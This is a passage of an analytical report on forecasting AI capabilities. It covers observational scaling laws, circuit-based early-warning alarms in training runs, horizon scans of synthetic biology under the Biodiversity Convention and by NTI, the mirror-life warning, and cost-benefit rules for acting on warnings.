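A model family usually has only three to five sizes, and with so few points a steep but smooth curve looks like a jump. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) filled in the curve by combining data from 77 public models in 21 families.

Families differ in how much ability they get from the same amount of computation, so Ruan and colleagues compared models by test results instead. They took scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming and looked for the few underlying factors that best accounted for the differences between models. Three factors explained about 97% of the variation, and the first, a kind of general ability, explained nearly 80%. They then fitted an S-shaped curve linking these factors to the score on a harder task:

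predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b*₁*S*₁ + *b*₂*S*₂ + *b*₃*S*₃)),

where *S*₁ to *S*₃ are a model's values on the three factors and the data determine the other numbers.

To test the curve, Ruan and colleagues usually fitted it to the 47 models trained with no more computation than the smallest Llama 2, then predicted how the other 30 would perform. Those 30 included the largest Llama 2, which took about ten times as much computation as the smallest. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, which Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. For two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the computation limit to a quarter of its usual level because too many of the weaker models were already close to perfect. The curves often predicted where performance would rise steeply using models that were only slightly above chance, and their squared errors were much smaller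 than those of forecasts based on training computation. In May 2024 the team also published its formulas in advance, and it reports that they remained accurate on 20 models collected by that September, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

In a separate test on agent tasks, which require a model to take actions over many rounds, the researchers predicted GPT-4's results from those of weaker models. Programming ability was especially important.

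To predict a stronger model's score on a task, Ruan and colleagues used that model's scores on the standard tests, which a horizon scanner doesn't have for a future model. The method can therefore estimate what else a model will be able to do once it reaches a given general level, but predicting when it will reach that level requires another forecast. Within a model family, the main factor rises steadily with the logarithm of training computation, so a developer that knows its next budget can estimate that factor for its next model. Outsiders would have to extrapolate the general trend, and they would also need harder standard tests than those of 2024, many of which are now saturated.

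Later work has mostly improved the statistics. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) allows for systematic differences between model families and attaches a margin of uncertainty to each prediction. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) covers 133 tests and 84 models and estimates scores that nobody has measured, which make up more than three quarters of the possible test-model combinations. However, it recommends the approach of Ruan and colleagues for predicting the scores of a model stronger than any in the data.

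### Signals inside a training run

Comparing models of different sizes cannot explain why two models of the same size, trained in the same way, gain an ability at different times. Researchers have to examine the training run itself to predict those times.

The best-understood example is copying. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text and "Ada" appears again later, a model with this ability predicts that "Lovelace" will follow. This ability depends on two components called attention heads. A previous-token head marks each word with the word that came before it. An induction head then locates the word marked "Ada", which is "Lovelace", and copies it. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study of 34 transformers in which every model with more than one layer acquired this ability abruptly. The previous-token heads formed before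 the induction heads.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used that order of events as an alarm. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different random starting values. Copying emerged between steps 5,650 and 7,400 of training. The alarm went off when the previous-token head reached a fixed strength. The order of the alarms closely matched the order in which the models later learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). The median alarm came 975 steps before copying emerged, or about 15% of the run.

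For comparison, Howe set an alarm on training loss and chose its level with hindsight to give it the best chance. It ranked the runs equally well, with the same correlation of 0.977. But it went off a median of only 50 steps before the ability arrived, and in at least one run it went off afterward, so it was mostly detecting the jump as it happened. A high correlation alone is therefore poor evidence that an alarm gives early warning.

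Howe used half the runs to set a margin of error, and the resulting 300-step window contained the jump in all 15 of the other runs. Without the alarm, the window would have had to cover the whole range of 1,750 steps. The same rule, fixed in advance, succeeded in 10 of 10 new runs with a wider model and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

A forecast based on a fixed gap between alarm and ability would have failed when Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, because the gap more than doubled. The proportion stayed roughly constant. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the ability, so an alarm at step 5,000 implies copying at about step 5,950. A forecast based on this proportion was right in all five new runs, although five successes are compatible with a true success rate of about half.

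### A language built to cause false alarms

Howe also trained 15 models that could not learn to copy, a control missing from most work on predicting jumps. Ten were trained on a language without repetition, so they had nothing to copy, and five had only one layer, too few to form the circuit. The alarm did not go off for any of them.

Howe then designed a language in which knowing the previous word helps with ordinary prediction, so training favored the previous-token head whether or not a model could learn to copy. In ten runs where copying was impossible, the simple rule gave a false alarm every time.

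A combined rule, which also required early signs of copying in the model's behaviour at the same check, gave no false alarms. In ten runs where the models could learn to copy, it ranked the runs perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Neither signal was reliable alone, as the early behaviour also set off false alarms in two of those ten runs.

Across all the experiments, the combined rule gave no false alarms in 33 runs without the ability. That is a good result, but a true false-alarm rate of up to about 10% could still produce it. The runs were also variations on a few designs, and real training data may contain traps that nobody has thought to test.

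Checks on public models support the order of events but not the precise timing. The early circuit appeared before copying in Pythia and in two generations of OLMo, another open model family. But all five Pythia series that Howe examined gained the ability to copy after the same amount of text, and each had only one run per setting, so they could not show whether the alarm explains differences between otherwise identical runs.

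The paper is a preprint by a single author, and no journal or conference appears to have reviewed it. Howe recorded the predictions publicly before collecting the data, but in the project's own repository rather than with an independent registry. The main experiments used tiny models on a single graphics card and covered one ability whose mechanism other researchers had already worked out.

The need for a known mechanism is probably the most serious limitation, because nobody knows the corresponding early circuit for most capabilities of concern. Howe also tried a more general signal that would not need this knowledge, in experiments on grokking, where a model suddenly begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. The signal at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it gave false alarms in a planned second test and turned out to respond largely to changes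 Howe had made to the training.

### Who could use these methods

A developer could use all of these methods, because it has the small models, the snapshots and the internal measurements, and can fine-tune any of its models. But even a large developer normally trains its biggest model only once, so it would lack the repeated runs that Howe used to calibrate the circuit alarm. It would have to calibrate on small models and hope that the same proportion holds for the large one. If it did, and an ability emerged at the end of a three-month run, the alarm would come about two weeks earlier. That would be enough time to schedule extra tests or stop the run, but not to prepare anyone outside the company.

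Public institutes and universities can apply the fine-tuning method to open-weight models, preferably those whose developers also publish snapshots from training. The results may not carry over to a company's private models, because models trained differently can have the same loss but different abilities. Studying trends across public models is the most accessible option, since it requires only test scores. Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models were enough to reproduce their main results on prompting techniques, including the gain from step-by-step prompting. They could predict that gain only because the technique already existed.

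Outsiders rarely see a training run in progress, but before a large run begins, a government could ask the developer to list the abilities it expects the model to have, and later to compare the list with the finished model. The list should also include abilities the developer expects the model to lack, so that the comparison shows whether any of them appeared.

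## How synthetic biology oversight has used standing scans

Synthetic biology uses engineering methods to design new genes, cells and organisms or rework existing ones. Its products include yeast that makes medicines and insects altered to shrink their own population.

Regulators can't follow synthetic biology research from the inside the way an AI developer can follow its own training run. Two organisations have therefore set up standing scans, which are meant to review the same field at regular intervals. One scan belongs to a United Nations treaty and appears to have completed one round since governments first called for it in 2018. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) runs the other and published its first two reports within a few months of each other in 2026.

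### A treaty's four steps

Nearly every country is a party to the Convention on Biological Diversity, but the United States is not. The treaty's objectives are to conserve biodiversity, use it sustainably, and share the benefits of genetic resources fairly. Its governing body, the Conference of the Parties (COP), normally meets every two years.

In decision 14/19, of November 2018, the conference agreed that "broad and regular" horizon scanning, monitoring and assessment of new developments in synthetic biology was needed. It agreed on a procedure four years later, in decision 15/31 of December 2022, with four steps: gathering information, organising it, assessing it and reporting the outcome. The treaty's secretariat coordinates the first two steps, and a group of experts coordinates the assessment and helps to report the outcome. The conference approved the process for only one intersessional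 period, the interval between two of its meetings.

Even that was contentious. Third World Network, an advocacy organisation for developing countries, reports that some negotiators worried about setting a precedent. The main proponent of that argument also used it to get references to horizon scanning deleted from a separate text on capacity-building.

The expert group first met in Montreal in July 2023. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the multidisciplinary Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Synthetic Biology* (2023) lists 25 of the 37 selected experts as attending. Seven of the absentees came from governments, including those of Burundi, Colombia and the Philippines, and visa delays kept some of them away. The group included the Global Industry Coalition as well as critics of the industry such as Friends of the Earth and Third World Network. Luke Kemp, first author of the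 2020 bioengineering scan, explained how such scans work. Some members wanted a permanent observatory to gather information between rounds, and the group put that idea off until its second meeting.

### How 54 topics became five

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Considerations on synthetic biology pursuant to decision 15/31* (2024) describes how the secretariat drew up a starting list and the experts cut it in three stages.

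| Stage | Topics left | How they were chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Starting list | 54 | The secretariat drew on a 2019 expert report, a technical review, submissions and an online forum |
| Shortlist, September 2023 | 37 | Each expert backed up to five topics or proposed new ones; 33 old topics found a backer and four new ones joined |
| Priority list, October 2023 | 17 | Experts scored every topic from 1 to 1,000, and the group kept those with a positive z-score |
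| Detailed assessment, early 2024 | 5 | The group picked them from the 17 |

The final five were self-spreading vaccines for wildlife, self-limiting insects, gene drives against invasive species and disease carriers, the use of AI in synthetic biology, and the unequal participation of developing countries.

Each stage favoured familiar topics. Of the 37 topics on the shortlist, 33 (89%) came from the secretariat's list, which was based largely on older documents. The process also dropped 21 topics that none of the 31 experts who sent in suggestions had chosen. This is a sensible way to save time, but it can miss weak signals, which by definition few people have noticed, because a panel of 31 may include none of those people.

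The scores combined a topic's impact on the treaty's objectives, its relevance to member countries, and its urgency, but not its novelty. A z-score cut-off at zero tends to keep about half of whatever is on the list. The experts would therefore have kept some topics and dropped many others even if all 37 had been grave dangers or all had been trivial. A group that wants to know how many topics deserve attention needs a fixed standard, such as "likely to reach field trials within five years".

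The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2024) explains that the experts assessed the five topics at a meeting from 29 January to 2 February 2024 but ran out of time for the other 12. Those 12 included recreating viruses from synthetic DNA and the biosecurity implications of synthetic biology in general. The US National Academies had put recreating known viruses near the top of their own ranking in 2018. Neither list can replace the other, because the National Academies' committee was looking for threats to defend against, while the treaty's experts were looking for effects on biodiversity.

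The group described existing uses of AI, such as language models, protein design tools and automated laboratories. It also cited crop plants engineered to emit a fluorescent signal that a digital farming system can read. The group concluded that synthetic biology and AI were both advancing faster than regulation and risk assessment. It gave no dates or probabilities for what might come next.

Alongside the experts' work, the secretariat reviewed publications from 2012 to 2023. Experts can flag unpublished work, while a literature review covers the field more evenly. Using both methods was one of the better features of the design because they have different weaknesses.

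### What the reviewers objected to

The secretariat then invited comments on the results and the method. Six member countries, the United States and nine organisations replied. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthesis of peer review comments on the outcomes and methodology* (2024) summarises their comments, mostly without naming the respondents. Three countries and five organisations welcomed the results, and one country rejected them.

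Several reviewers thought the group had dwelt on harms and said little about benefits. They also argued, in general terms, that it had paid too little attention to the drawbacks of the alternatives. If an engineered insect is not released, for example, farmers may go on spraying. One country noted that researchers do most synthetic biology work under containment and move outdoors in stages, collecting safety data as they go.

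Some reviewers also doubted that the group had enough technical expertise, pointing to generalisations in the text and a lack of citations. They observed that self-limiting insects might not be a new topic, because researchers had more than a decade of experience with modified insects. Reviewers of the AI assessment complained that it never connected the use of AI in design with any particular effect on biodiversity. That criticism seems right. A design tool affects wildlife only through what people make with it, so the assessment would have been more useful if it had traced how a few such products could affect biodiversity.

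One submission objected that the group had filtered topics by debate rather than by standardised scores. This is only partly fair, since the experts scored the 37 topics in much the same way as the bioengineering panels did. But the first selection depended on who happened to nominate what, and a single score from 1 to 1,000 for three criteria leaves experts plenty of room for interpretation.

One reviewer also disputed the group's central claim that technology was outpacing regulation, answering that no application on the market, or ready for it, had outpaced the rules it needed. Both claims can be true, because the experts were comparing rates of progress while the reviewer was comparing finished products with existing rules. A field can move faster than its regulators for years before anybody tries to sell something the rules cannot handle, and a scan could be useful during those years.

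Reviewers also disagreed about the length of the cycle. Some thought it had been too short for good work, and others wanted to keep it at two years. The secretariat and the experts had meanwhile drafted a refined seven-step method, which separates choosing the topics from assessing them and adds a second round of information gathering between the two. The secretariat conceded that the monitoring part of "scanning, monitoring and assessment" might need further development. Without monitoring, nobody is responsible for checking later whether the five trends developed as the experts described.

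### Whether to do it again

The next conference, COP 16 in Cali, Colombia, had to decide whether to continue the scanning. Third World Network reports that delegates came with opposing views and a draft full of disputed passages. Many developing countries prioritized an action plan that would help them take part in synthetic biology.

In decision 16/21, adopted on 1 November 2024, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity acknowledged the experts' work and, in the first numbered paragraph, stressed the "urgent need" for capacity-building and access to technology. A footnote cites annexes I, II, III and V of the document in which the secretariat had presented the scan's results. It omits annex IV, which contained the refined method for future rounds and which the secretariat had proposed for adoption. Governments appear to have accepted the results of the first round without committing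 themselves to a second.

In 2026, governments had still not agreed on wording that recognized the need for horizon scanning under the Convention on Biological Diversity, nearly eight years after they had agreed that it was needed. The draft decision that the scientific meeting sent to COP 17 had the phrase "recognizing the need" in square brackets, which negotiators use to mark text they haven't agreed on. Third World Network attributes the stalemate partly to lack of time and reports that a parallel meeting on implementation went slightly better.

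COP 17 ended in Yerevan, Armenia, on 31 October 2026. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists synthetic biology among the scientific topics on which governments adopted decisions. That listing does not show whether the scan will resume.

The argument for continuing rests on precaution and fairness. In a 2026 briefing, Third World Network points out that precaution is a founding principle of the treaty, and that governments must hear of a technology early to assess its safety and social effects in time. Third World Network's *Horizon scanning, monitoring and assessment* (2024) adds that developing countries need the capacity to scan and assess for themselves. Companies and institutes in rich countries do most of the development, but field trials may take place elsewhere, and a ministry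 with, say, two biosafety officers cannot read the whole field's literature. A shared scan would help such a ministry more than it would help Germany or China. Third World Network also wants independent assessment because companies make unverified claims about the benefits of what they sell.

Critics argue that a scan under a precautionary treaty will tend to treat every new technique as a threat. Governments that see a list of possible harms without the expected benefits may block a tool that would have helped conservation or food production. Existing rules already require a case-by-case risk assessment for many modified organisms, so a further process may duplicate work and use up a small budget. One reviewer saw no need to continue the scanning.

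Much of this quarrel is about assessing developments, where values matter and delegates have interests to defend, and much less is about detecting them. Whether anyone has tested a self-spreading vaccine outdoors, for example, is a factual question with the same answer for an industry lobbyist and an environmental campaigner. If the secretariat first published a dated register of developments, and the experts argued about benefits and harms in a separate document, governments could use the register even in years when the experts did not reach agreement.

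### Two scans of AI in biology

NTI, a private organisation, doesn't need the consent of nearly 200 governments to run a scan. It plans to scan AI in the life sciences every six months, drawing on literature, 10 to 20 experts and a working group's review. It invites new experts each time and asks earlier ones back for continuity.

The first scan, *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* (Teran, 2026), drew on interviews and other exchanges with 21 experts in late 2025 and came out in March 2026. The second followed that spring. The table compares some of the first scan's main predictions with the second scan's findings.

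| First scan's prediction | Window | Position in the second scan |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents will work much better with biological software | 6 to 18 months | General coding agents had improved, but some experts saw a pause in linking language models to outside biological tools |
| Automated laboratories will improve, moving towards rooms with no staff | 6 to 18 months | Most could still automate only particular workflows |
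| A second wave of protein and genome models will give more accurate results | 6 to 18 months | Steady refinement; one new protein design tool ran about ten times faster than its predecessor |
| Systems will design, test and refine molecules in a closed loop | 6 to 18 months | GPT-5 had designed and run 36,000 experiments with the company Ginkgo Bioworks |
| Language models will run biological workflows as well as experts or better | 2 to 5 years | No verdict yet |

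The experts disagreed on several points that affect these predictions. Some considered models such as Evo revolutionary, while others found these models, which generate DNA sequences the way a language model generates text, underwhelming. Some thought scientists already had enough data and lacked only a system capable of connecting it. Others considered the data too messy and incomplete for any major advance. They also disagreed on whether AI companies would keep up their voluntary safety practices.

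The argument about data matters most to a scanner. If the optimists are right, a better general model could bring a sudden gain in biology without any warning from the laboratory. On the others' view, large new datasets should come first, and a scanner can watch for them. Teran reasonably leaves the question open but doesn't say how many of the 21 took each side, so a reader can't tell whether they split evenly or only one disagreed.

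Teran's second *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) concludes that the trajectory "continues largely as expected". This is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because most of the first scan's predictions were not yet due. The second scan covers interviews and developments up to 1 April 2026, only weeks after the first scan was published and about six months or less after its interviews. The first scan predicted a second wave, but the new protein design tool, RFdiffusion3, had already come out in December 2025, three months before that scan was published.

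According to Teran, laboratory automation had not brought the transformation that some had anticipated. The experts also reported that ordinary coding agents had done more than the dedicated scientific agents of mid-2025 to make biological software easier to use. This result had been predicted, but it came from a different kind of tool, so a scanner watching only the specialised products could have missed it.

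Two large AI models came out in April, after the interviews had closed, and Teran added a late section under a heading that called them "step-changes". Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 30% of the problems that a panel of specialists had been unable to solve in a new bioinformatics test. The document therefore describes steady, incremental progress up to 1 April and a sudden advance within the following month. Teran was right to add the section, which shows how quickly a half-yearly scan of this subject goes out of date.

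### Rewriting a prediction so that it can be scored

NTI's scans contain no probabilities. Their authors and experts write that something is "likely" or "expected", and one reader may take "likely" to mean 55% and another 90%. The scans also have no criteria for deciding whether a prediction came true. A development that arrives after 20 months falls in a gap between the first and second time windows.

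The closed-loop prediction is hard to judge. On a generous reading, GPT-5's 36,000 experiments had already fulfilled it, though a strict judge would object that the system could follow only one kind of workflow. The timing is also unclear. In the second scan, Teran expects "lab-in-the-loop" models, which also retrain themselves on the results, within two to five years, and warns that they could produce compounding gains. In a commentary on the same scan, Teran anticipates closed-loop systems with compounding gains "in the coming months". Teran may be describing two different developments or giving two dates for the same one.

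Here is a harmless version of the prediction that somebody could score:

There is a 40% probability that, by 30 September 2027, a research group independent of the AI system's developer will have published a study in which the system completed at least ten consecutive rounds of designing, making and testing variants of a laundry detergent enzyme, with no person choosing or changing a design between rounds. Staff may load materials and repair equipment.

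The date is 18 months after the first scan appeared. The requirement for an independent group excludes company demonstrations, including OpenAI's with Ginkgo. Ten rounds is an arbitrary number, but any number is more precise than the phrase "capable of". The clause about staff settles in advance whether a person who refills a machine is "in the loop".

The 40% figure is invented; in a real scan, each expert would give an estimate privately and NTI would publish the spread. A single 40% forecast says little about a forecaster's accuracy because it is consistent with either outcome. With 20 or 30 such forecasts, a reader could check whether the events happened about 40% of the time. NTI already invites some of the same people back every six months, so it could start collecting these forecasts with little extra work.

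A precise question can also exclude results that are just as important. A system that did the same for a medicine, or in nine rounds, would count as a failure. The scan should keep describing the general picture in prose and add a page of scorable questions.

### Mirror life

The best-known early warning in recent biology, about mirror organisms, came from neither kind of standing scan. Many of life's molecules have a handedness, like gloves. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror organism, which nobody has made, would have the opposite handedness.

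In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Adamala and Agashe, published *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* in the journal *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. They warned that mirror bacteria might largely escape recognition by the immune systems and natural predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They thought creating such bacteria was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. They recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to pay for it, unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was not real. They did not object to mirror-image molecules themselves, some of which could make useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

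Mirror life is absent from the 20 issues in the horizon scan that Wintle and colleagues published in 2017 and from the 20 in Kemp and colleagues' 2020 scan, although both panels could include developments more than ten years away. It is also absent from the 17 topics that the treaty's experts prioritized in October 2023, 14 months before the warning. Chemists had already discussed mirror-image cells in public for years, and *Wired* ran an article on the possible dangers in 2010.

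The scanners had a signal, but they probably had nobody who had worked out its consequences. Someone who knows mirror-image chemistry sees a difficult and interesting project, and an immunologist may never have heard of it. To see the danger, people from both fields had to work on one question long enough to write a long report on it. A panel that gets through 50 or 80 issues in a few rounds cannot do that. The urgency criterion in the treaty's scoring would also have counted against a capability at least ten years away, even though a long lead time makes an early warning valuable.

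The response was quick by the standards of international science. Some of the signatories had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up that goal. Scientists, funders and policy specialists discussed the risk at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Neither the conferences nor the committee can bind a government. Some researchers have objected that a mirror cell is so far off that the alarm could do more harm than good by discouraging work on useful mirror molecules.

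Nobody can yet say whether the warning about mirror bacteria was correct. If researchers continue to refrain from making one, the prediction that it would be dangerous will remain untested, and the records will not show whether the warning prevented harm or was a false alarm. The claim about feasibility is easier to check, because chemists will keep publishing work on the components whether or not anyone assembles them.

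### What the scans changed

Mirror life is the only one of these cases with a visible effect on research. Identifiable researchers stopped a specific line of work and explained why.

The Convention's scan mostly influenced the Convention's own documents. Governments cited the results in decision 16/21 and stressed capacity-building, which fits the experts' finding about unequal participation. But developing countries had their own reasons to press for capacity-building and would surely have done so without a scan. The finding may have made the list of five topics because it was already a political priority. It is a policy issue rather than a technology, and the secretariat foresaw that the standard form for assessing the topics might not fit it.

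Teran names the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act as the most significant policy development of the period. The bill would require American suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders and verify their customers. Two senators introduced it on 4 February 2026, before NTI's first scan appeared in March, so the scan did not contribute to its introduction, though years of advocacy by NTI and its partners may well have helped. The scan could still influence the details, since Teran reports doubts about whether the bill's screening method will keep up with AI design tools.

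Two half-yearly reports and one treaty cycle are too few to judge whether standing scans work, but they suggest that a scan needs a reader who is ready to act on it. The researchers who warned about mirror life asked one thing of a small number of laboratories and funders, many of whom they knew personally. The treaty's experts gave every member government five topics and a long list of considerations.

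### From biology to AI

The Convention's secretariat published every topic considered during the round, including those the experts dropped. This practice would suit AI scans well, because calculating a false-alarm rate requires the full list. If each topic also had a deadline and a test, researchers could score the whole list in 2030.

Outside review of the method would also work for AI. The reviewers in synthetic biology included critics who thought the exercise was biased, and several of their complaints were correct, so a scan of AI would need both AI companies and their opponents among its reviewers. NTI's practice of mixing returning experts with new ones is also worth copying, because returning experts can say what has changed since last time and new ones may know of techniques the others have missed.

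The differences between the fields affect how often a scan has to run and where it gets its information.

| | Synthetic biology | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Experiments take time because cells have to grow and many designs fail | A new way of using an existing model can spread within days |
| Physical barriers | Making a design requires a laboratory, materials and practical skill | Training a leading model requires vast computing power, but running a released one requires much less |
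| Public traces | Papers, patents, grants and applications for field trials | Papers and chip purchases, while companies keep many results to themselves |
| People who know first | Often university scientists, who want to publish | Often company staff, who may not be allowed to speak |

The Convention's round took over 22 months from the decision that authorised it to the one that received its results. In that time, the length of tasks AI models can complete would double more than seven times at METR's 89-day doubling time, or between five and six times at Anthropic's four-month rate. Experts' rankings of AI topics from the start of the round would therefore be based on much less capable models than those available at the end. Even between half-yearly scans, task length would double twice at the faster rate.

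Competitors can also copy a capability quickly. Teran reports that an open-source rival to AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, appeared six months after the original, with comparable abilities and a quarter of the training computation. A capability that one company holds during one NTI scan could therefore be available to anyone by the next. For AI, a team would do better to add to its register of signals continuously and publish a short update whenever a major model or technique appears, as Teran did in April. The slower panel could then meet twice a year to judge the combined significance of the updates.

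Secrecy is harder to design around, and biology, like AI, is becoming more secretive. Teran describes companies that train on private data and give outsiders no access to their latest models. Isomorphic Labs, which designs medicines, attributed large gains in performance to data and methods it has not made public. Such secrecy may prevent some misuse, but scanners also learn less about what the models can do. NTI can interview people in industry, and an AI scan could go further by interviewing employees confidentially and letting them give estimates without revealing how they know. If the scan relies on volunteers, though, the companies with the most to hide will still be the ones scanners learn least from.

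The mirror life warning would be especially hard to repeat in AI. It worked partly because the scientists closest to developing the capability were willing to forgo it, and because nobody expected to make large profits from mirror bacteria soon. An AI developer that gave up a promising technique would have to trust its competitors to do the same. The process that led the scientists to their warning is easier to copy. A team scanning AI could reserve part of its budget each year for one neglected idea, and pay people from several fields to spend months working out what would follow if it succeeded.

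## Deciding what a warning should trigger

Anyone who receives a warning has to choose a response before knowing whether the warning is right. The basic rule weighs the cost of preparing against the loss from being unprepared. Let *p* be the probability of the event, *C* the cost of preparing, and *L* the loss that preparing would avert if the event happened. Preparing is worthwhile, on average, when

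*p* > *C*/*L*.

If preparing for a capability costs one unit and averts a loss of five, it is worthwhile when the capability has more than a 20% chance of arriving. In the earlier example of a precursor indicator, experts put that chance at 10%, too low to justify preparing. The alarm raised it to 31%, which is high enough.

*L* covers only the loss that preparation can prevent. If a disaster would be twice as bad as people thought, but preparing would still prevent only five units of loss, the threshold stays at 20%.

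In the same example, the capability arrives in 10 of 100 cases. The indicator fires in 26 cases, including 8 of those 10, so about 31% of its alarms are correct.

| Policy | Cost of preparing | Avoidable losses suffered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never prepare | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Always prepare | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Prepare when the alarm fires | 26 | 10 | 36 |
| Prepare with perfect foresight | 10 | 0 | 10 |

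Without the indicator, the best policy is never to prepare. Following the alarm saves 14 units compared with never preparing, so the indicator is worth having if it costs less than 14 units to run over those 100 cases.

The same alarm is useless for some decisions. If it doesn't fire, the probability falls to 2.7%. A government that prepares whenever the probability is above 1% should prepare whether or not the alarm fires, and one that prepares only above 50% should not prepare in either case.

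### Disputed losses

The rule is hard to apply to AI because people disagree about every number in it. With so few past arrivals to learn from, the probability after an alarm could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 36%, a range that includes the 20% threshold.

Disagreement about the loss can matter even more. Suppose two advisers agree on the probability, but one thinks preparing would avert a loss of 2 units and the other thinks it would avert 50. The first would prepare only if the probability were above 50%, and the second would prepare if it were above 2%. The first will therefore oppose preparing even after the alarm, while the second would have prepared without it.

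RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* compares the consequences of preparing too late and too early. If AI that transforms the economy arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies may release dangerous capabilities without safeguards. If it arrives only in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have built testing facilities and trained staff earlier than necessary, but both will still have been useful.

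On the other side, money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones. Premature rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back open-source developers and hamper defensive uses of AI. People tend to underrate these drawbacks because nobody can count the inventions that a rule discouraged. RAND's researchers also warn that, taken to extremes, the argument from unequal costs can justify almost any amount of precaution. In the formula, a large enough *L* pushes the bar close to zero. One safeguard is to ask how much of the feared loss a measure would prevent, which may be very little if attackers can easily get around it.

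RAND's researchers recommend measures that are useful in many possible futures, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems. They say security measures should respond to what a model can do before its release, while job policies can mostly wait for measured effects on wages and employment. Governments would still have to arrange the money for retraining and unemployment insurance years in advance.

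### Five responses and the evidence each needs

A warning too weak to justify delaying a product may still justify a few days of investigation. The table gives invented ratios of cost to averted loss for five responses. Investigation prevents no loss by itself, so the averted loss for the early responses includes what later responses prevent because of them.

| Response | Example | Cost : loss averted | Probability needed |
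|---|---|---|---|
| Look closer | An analyst checks the finding and calls two specialists | 1 : 100 | 1% |
| Commission a new evaluation | Evaluators write and run a test for the capability | 1 : 25 | 4% |
| Share the finding | The developer informs a government institute in confidence | 1 : 20 | 5% |
| Add safeguards | The developer filters requests or admits only vetted users | 1 : 5 | 20% |
| Delay release | The developer holds the model back until the safeguards work | 1 : 2 | 50% |

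The experts' starting estimate of 10% is already high enough to justify the first three responses. The alarm raises the estimate to 31%, which also justifies safeguards. A warning from a second indicator would raise it to 64% and justify a delay if the two indicators' errors were independent. If they tended to be wrong together, the estimate would reach only 40%, which is too low for a delay, so a team should check how the errors are related before recommending one.

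The costs and benefits of each response also depend on the others. Suppose a delay costs 4 units and would avert a loss of 8 on its own, so it is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 50%. If safeguards already avert 5 of those 8 units, the delay averts only 3 more and isn't worth its cost at any probability.

If evaluators need six months to build a test and the warning comes four months before the capability does, the test will arrive too late. The longer teams wait for stronger evidence, the less harm a slow response can prevent, so they should start work that takes a long time but few resources while a warning is still weak.

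Sharing a finding costs little money, but it can reveal a company's methods to competitors or help people who want to misuse the capability. Apollo Research therefore proposes that, as soon as developers find precursor skills and before release, they report them confidentially to AI safety institutes and similar bodies, such as the European Union's AI Office. These bodies would protect the information more strictly the closer the skill is to a red line, and would alert counterparts abroad that could keep it secure.

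### Promises made in advance

A company can wait for a warning before deciding how to respond, or commit to a response beforehand. When a worrying result arrives, the company may have already spent heavily on the model and promised customers a release date, which gives its managers a strong incentive to find fault with the test. If they agreed on the threshold and the response a year earlier, colleagues and outsiders can hold them to that agreement.

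Researchers have criticised companies' safety policies for vague thresholds, too few risk levels and a lack of outside verification. Apollo Research proposes much finer steps, using precursor skills as tripwires so that a company would respond to each stage on the way to a dangerous capability. Standards bodies could eventually define the stages for the whole industry, after leading developers reach a preliminary agreement.

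RAND's researchers are sceptical of tripwires that automatically set off a response. They point out that AI systems have passed professional examinations and reached near-maximum scores on tests meant to last for years, yet policy did not change dramatically after any single milestone. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, experts dispute what it means when a model crosses one, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody could fully foresee. The researchers prefer to use indicators to organise a continuing assessment.

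Governments had mostly not promised to do anything when a model passed a bar exam, so their inaction is weak evidence about whether promises work. A stronger objection to promising a response in advance is that circumstances may change. For instance, a threshold for help with cyberattacks might make no sense if defenders had gained even more from the same model.

RAND's own recommendations include fixed triggers for *reassessment*, which suggests a compromise. Minor responses can be automatic, because a false alarm then wastes little. If an indicator passes a set level, the company might have to run a named evaluation within 30 days and tell the authorities the result. For a more disruptive response such as a delay, it could commit to holding the release unless a named executive explained in writing why it should go ahead. The executive would keep some discretion but could no longer ignore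 the warning quietly.

Competition puts pressure on any such promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Some safety frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses for when a company considers advancing its own models because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. At a meeting with developers on 17 July 2026, the EU's AI Office insisted that such clauses were for exceptional circumstances and needed appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. If companies use these clauses freely, one developer's decision to ignore a warning could release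 the others from their promises.

### What developers agree to foresee

At least 12 companies had published or adopted safety frameworks by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of the year, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). These frameworks describe the tests and safeguards a developer intends to use as its models become more capable. Because evaluations come late, a developer whose framework ties action to test results will also react late unless it estimates when its models will reach the next threshold.

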